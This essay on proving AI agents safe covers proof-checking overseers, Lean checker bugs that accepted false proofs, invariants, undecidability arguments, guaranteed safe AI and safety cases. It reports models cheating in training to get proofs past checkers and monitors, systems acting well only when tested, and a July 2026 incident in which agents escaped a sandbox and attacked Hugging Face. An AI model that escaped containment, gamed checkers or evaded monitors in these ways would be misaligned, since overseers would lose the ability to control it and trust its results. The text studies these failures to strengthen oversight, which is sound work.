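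But an overseer has to deal with deliberately constructed input, and for that purpose the design failed at least twice. The old Nanoda accepted the false disproof, and Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs that led to the September fixes. The one-hour fix time is counted from Gopinathan's report, which came three days after Kumar published the disproof and an unknown time after the error became exploitable. An attacker would have had no reason to report the error. The disproof also attracted scrutiny because its conclusion was sensational, whereas a false proof of Safe(a) would look like all the other safety proofs the overseer receives.

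*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its authors, who give their names as Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that is flawed but passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. He argues that AI companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way regularly learn to cheat. He considers it unclear whether OpenAI's models found the errors they did on request or while cheating in training. Both warn that a model trained to get past the kernel and its human or AI monitors could probably deceive many people.

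Thomas also expects more errors and cheating, but he thinks experts would find the flaw in time. The exported proof is plain data, so they can examine it in many ways without running hostile code. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof produces an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source. He hopes there will eventually be too many different kernels for one false proof to get past them all.

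Even if Thomas wins, 48 hours is a long time for the backup server. An overseer that runs a program as soon as its checkers agree gives experts no time to look for a flaw. Its designers could make it wait before running any program that could reach the backup server, and recheck every stored proof whenever someone fixes a checker.

They can also choose a simpler theory. Several of the Lean errors involved inductive types, which Thomas describes as a vulnerable spot. Lean's users define new kinds of data with them. Peano Arithmetic has nothing comparable, and its rules fit on a page. Several people could write checkers from the same specification without looking at each other's code, and each checker would also be short enough to verify.

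## What a verified safety guarantee still rests on

Suppose the backup server's designers have taken all these precautions, and every checker accepts a proof of Safe(a) for an AI agent a that keeps notes on the server. The overseer then lets the agent run. The designers now want to conclude that the real backup, on a real disk, is safe from the agent.

### One proof for every possible message

The disk has numbered blocks, and blocks 0 to 99 hold the backup. Inside the agent, a language model produces a stream of messages, and a few lines of ordinary code handle them. The code keeps a number p, which starts at 100 and gives the next block to write to. If a message is "restart", the code sets p back to 100. Otherwise it writes the message to block p and adds 1 to p.

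Safe(a) now has to cover every sequence of messages as well as every number of steps. It is still a Π1 sentence, because a single number can code both and a finite run checks each case. Tests can cover only some of the cases. According to Kang and Kim, a proof usually covers them all with an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, survives every step and rules out a violation. For the agent, the invariant is "p is at least 100":

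1. At the start, p is 100.
2. If p is at least 100 before a step, then after it p is either 100, unchanged or one higher, so it is still at least 100.
3. The code writes only to block p, so as long as p is at least 100, it doesn't touch the backup.

Induction on the number of steps shows that the agent never erases the backup. Each line of the proof concerns a single state or step, so nobody has to follow a run or understand the language model to check the proof. The proof would still hold if the designers installed a more capable model or an attacker chose every message.

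Finding an invariant can be harder than checking one. Suppose the code also keeps a gap d, which starts at 1, and adds d to p after each write. The message "double" doubles d. The agent is still safe, but "p is at least 100" no longer works as an invariant. If p were 100 and d were −5, the next write would move p to 95. No real run reaches that state, but line 2 has to cover every state in which the proposed invariant holds. Every step preserves the stronger property "p is at least 100 and d is at least 1".

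A real computer has finite memory, so in principle we could check every state instead of using an invariant. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and checking them all would also be a proof. But as Kang and Kim point out, real machines have billions of bits, so nobody can check them all.

### Four conditions

Kang and Kim give four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof shows that a deployed system is safe, and the proof establishes none of them.

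| Condition | How it could fail for the agent | When to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It accepts a text that isn't a proof | Once for each version of the checker |
| T is consistent | T proves Safe(a) for every program | Once for T |
| The formal definition of safety says what the designers meant | The agent makes the backup unreadable without erasing it | Once for each definition |
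| The mathematical model fits the deployed system | The real code does something the model leaves out | For every deployed system, and again when it changes |

The soundness of the checker and the consistency of T can be stated as Π1 sentences, so designers can try to prove them in another theory. Consistency is enough here because Safe(a) is also Π1. Whether a definition matches what people meant by it, or a model matches a physical server, can't be stated in arithmetic, so someone has to compare the two.

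For example, suppose the backup is encrypted and the only copy of the key is in block 200. The agent's 101st note overwrites the key unless a restart comes first. Blocks 0 to 99 are still intact, so Safe(a) is true, but nobody can read the backup. People can find this mistake by thinking about what the definition leaves out. Once they correct it, the new definition works for every submitted program until the designers want to enforce a different requirement.

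The model can be wrong even if the definition is right. In the proof, p is a number that can grow without limit. The server's code might store it in 32 bits, and then it would return to 0 after 4,294,967,295. On a large enough disk, an agent that wrote a thousand notes a second and never restarted would reach the backup after about 50 days. The proof would still be correct, but it would describe a different program from the one on the server. If the designers put 32-bit numbers into the model, line 2 of the proof fails, which reveals the problem. The improved model still assumes that no other program changes p and that the disk writes to the block it is given.

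Kang and Kim say that checkers, theories and definitions can be shared across proofs, but that designers must check whether the model fits the system for each new deployment, because an adversary tests that fit on the deployed system. They interpret the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as a mismatch between model and system, because a service treated in the tests only as a source of software packages could also make other requests.

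A sandbox doesn't remove the need for this comparison. It blocks only what passes through it, so its designers must establish that every way out passes through it. The same limit applies to the code that handles the agent's messages. The proof assumes that the language model can affect the disk only by sending messages. If the model can also run commands on the server, the invariant doesn't constrain what those commands do to the disk.

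### What undecidability does and doesn't rule out

Some writers argue that no guarantee of this sort is possible for advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a general AI system infallibly, completely and tractably, and that letting the system modify itself makes a lasting certificate impossible. To assess such arguments, we need to separate three claims:

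- No procedure correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe.
- Some safe programs have no safety proof in T.
- This particular program has no safety proof in T.

No procedure can correctly sort all programs by whether they erase the backup. Kang and Kim prove a version of this from Turing's theorem that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Take any program e and build a new one that first simulates e, without touching the disk, and then behaves like h, the program that erases the backup at its first step. The new program erases the backup exactly when e halts. A procedure that sorted all programs could therefore be used to decide which programs halt, which Turing's theorem rules out.

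It follows that some safe programs have no proof of safety in T. If every safe program had one, we could test any program by running it while searching for a proof that it is safe. The run would eventually erase the backup if the program were unsafe, and the search would eventually succeed if it were safe. A consistent T never proves an unsafe program safe, so this method would classify every program correctly, which is impossible. Infinitely many safe programs must lack proofs, because if only finitely many did, we could add a list of them to the method and it would still classify every program correctly.

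No procedure can sort all programs, but this implies nothing about any particular program. The note-keeping agent, for example, has a three-line proof. To show that a given program has no proof, we need an argument about that program, like the one for c, the program that searches for a contradiction in T and erases the backup if it finds one. The overseer can't make such an argument in T, because "Safe(a) has no proof in T" implies that T is consistent.

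Gumbau Mezquita's central result is a trilemma in which no verifier can be sound, complete (approving every safe system) and tractable. This is no objection to a proof-checking overseer, which gives up completeness from the start. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a procedure can check any single finite system, though in the worst case the check takes far too long, but criticises the 2025 argument by Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to machines that always halt makes alignment decidable. By a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can list all the sentences that hold in every finite structure, so checking one finite configuration at a time doesn't give a general method for all of them. But this theorem is again about all sentences at once, and a particular sentence can still have a proof. The agent's invariant works for a disk of any size, so one short proof covers infinitely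 many finite configurations.

The argument about self-modification has a similar flaw. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

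A small example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. The rule adds 1 to all of a program's answers if its answer to input 0 is 0, and otherwise adds 2 to all of them. The program that answers 2x to input x is safe, but its next version answers 2x + 1 and isn't, so the theorem applies to this rule. If the first program instead answers 2x + 2, its later versions answer 2x + 4, 2x + 6 and so on. Every version computes something new, yet all of them are safe, because the rule preserves an invariant across versions, namely that all answers are even and the answer to 0 is greater than 0.

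Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. This may be a problem for a supervisor that must predict the system's behavior, but an overseer only checks a proof, and its checker can be a short program that always finishes. Another theorem in the paper shows that a system can satisfy any verifier that observes finitely many of its answers and still misbehave on other inputs. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but the theorem applies only to verifiers that see just the system's answers, so it doesn't limit a proof about the agent's code.

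The claim that no AI system can certify itself is also too broad. The agent could write and submit the proof of Safe(a), since the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Gödel's second theorem prevents T from proving its own consistency, but it doesn't rule out a program proving in T that its own code never writes to block 7. The four conditions would still need support from elsewhere.

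### What the overseer loses by refusing

An overseer that demands a proof will refuse even some safe programs that have one, because the proof is too long or nobody has found it. Gumbau Mezquita notes that such a rule blocks a legitimate, safe action if its proof exceeds the allowed complexity. Better proof search helps, but Kang and Kim show that it can't prevent every such refusal. Any computable procedure that proposes a limited number of candidate proofs for each sentence before giving up will fail on infinitely many provable sentences, even if a model trained on every proof ever written chooses the candidates.

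A more practical difficulty arises when safety depends on an AI system's judgement. Suppose an agent may delete the old backup once its language model judges that a new copy is complete. A proof of safety would have to show that the model never judges wrongly, and verifying the few lines of code around the model wouldn't show that. The designers could instead have ordinary code compare the two copies bit by bit before it deletes anything, so that a mistaken judgement causes only a failed request. This fits Kang and Kim's advice to build a system that contains an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than to look for a proof afterwards.

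Refusing a program can also cause harm. If the disk starts to fail and the only available repair program has no safety proof, the overseer will refuse it and the backup will be lost. The overseer has still enforced Safe(a), which covers only the damage that programs do. The rule "no proof, no permission" is therefore good only where doing nothing is acceptable.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of assurance from single programs to AI systems acting in the world. Their approach has three parts:

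- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that harm never happens, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. Suppose the world model assigns exact fractions as probabilities to finitely many outcomes at each step. Then "for every n, the probability of losing the backup within n steps is at most one in a million" is a Π1 sentence, because a finite calculation settles it for each n. If T is consistent and proves this sentence, the limit holds in the world model. An estimate that only converges gives less assurance than a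 proven limit, since it may still be far off when the overseer has to decide.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give high confidence that an AI system is safe. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare this to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

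The main criticism of the proposal is that the verifier is the easier part and nobody knows how to write an adequate specification or world model for a system that deals with people. For the note-keeping agent, we needed a definition of erasing and a model of a disk. To prove that an AI assistant never harms anyone, we would need a definition of harm, an account of when an action causes it, and a model of how people respond to what they read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. Gumbau Mezquita cites work by Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, on the trade-off between verifying deeper properties and allowing for more complex environments.

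Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. Theoretical definitions of harm and causation already exist, and designers can sometimes define harm for one setting. Designers can also use several specifications together, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that less depends on getting one exactly right. Where possible, the world model should be cautious and allow more behaviour than the real system could produce. Testing also depends on strong assumptions, such as that the inputs in use will resemble those in the tests.

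Erring on the side of caution is the most useful of these suggestions for an overseer. The note-keeping agent is an example. Its proof holds whatever messages the language model sends, so no mistake about the model's behaviour can invalidate it. But this works only if the designers know every way in which the model can act, which is where the July sandbox failed. Caution is also less useful for more open-ended tasks. If a cautious world model includes the possibility that any sentence might lead some reader to harm, no assistant that writes sentences can be proved safe. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow properties of well-understood equipment, such as a disk, and least promising for a general guarantee against harm.

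### Safety cases

AI companies have turned to a less formal kind of argument, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that it poses no unacceptable risk.

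OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research and releases* page, the guidelines deal with technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for what it does, and not its later use. Their recommendations include attacking the sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps, keeping unalterable records of the agents' activity, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects misaligned behaviour.

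OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company now writes explicit safety cases before any reinforcement learning run it expects to raise capability significantly (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and several layers of protection so that the failure of one would not necessarily lead to harm. The company said it had concluded from the July incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

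Such an argument rests on test results and expert judgement, so no machine can check it like a proof, and new evidence can overturn it. For example, OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, but repeated failures don't prove that there is no way out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about the habit of listing risks, since a list can leave out the one that matters.

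A safety case is about the deployed system itself, so it can deal with questions that no proof in T can settle. A safety case for the note-keeping agent would contain the proof of Safe(a) and the names of the checkers that accepted it. It would also give the designers' reasons for believing that their definition covers every way of losing the backup, that the code stores p in enough bits, and that the language model has no other access to the disk. Most of the review work would go into those reasons, and the designers would have to repeat part of it whenever they changed the server.
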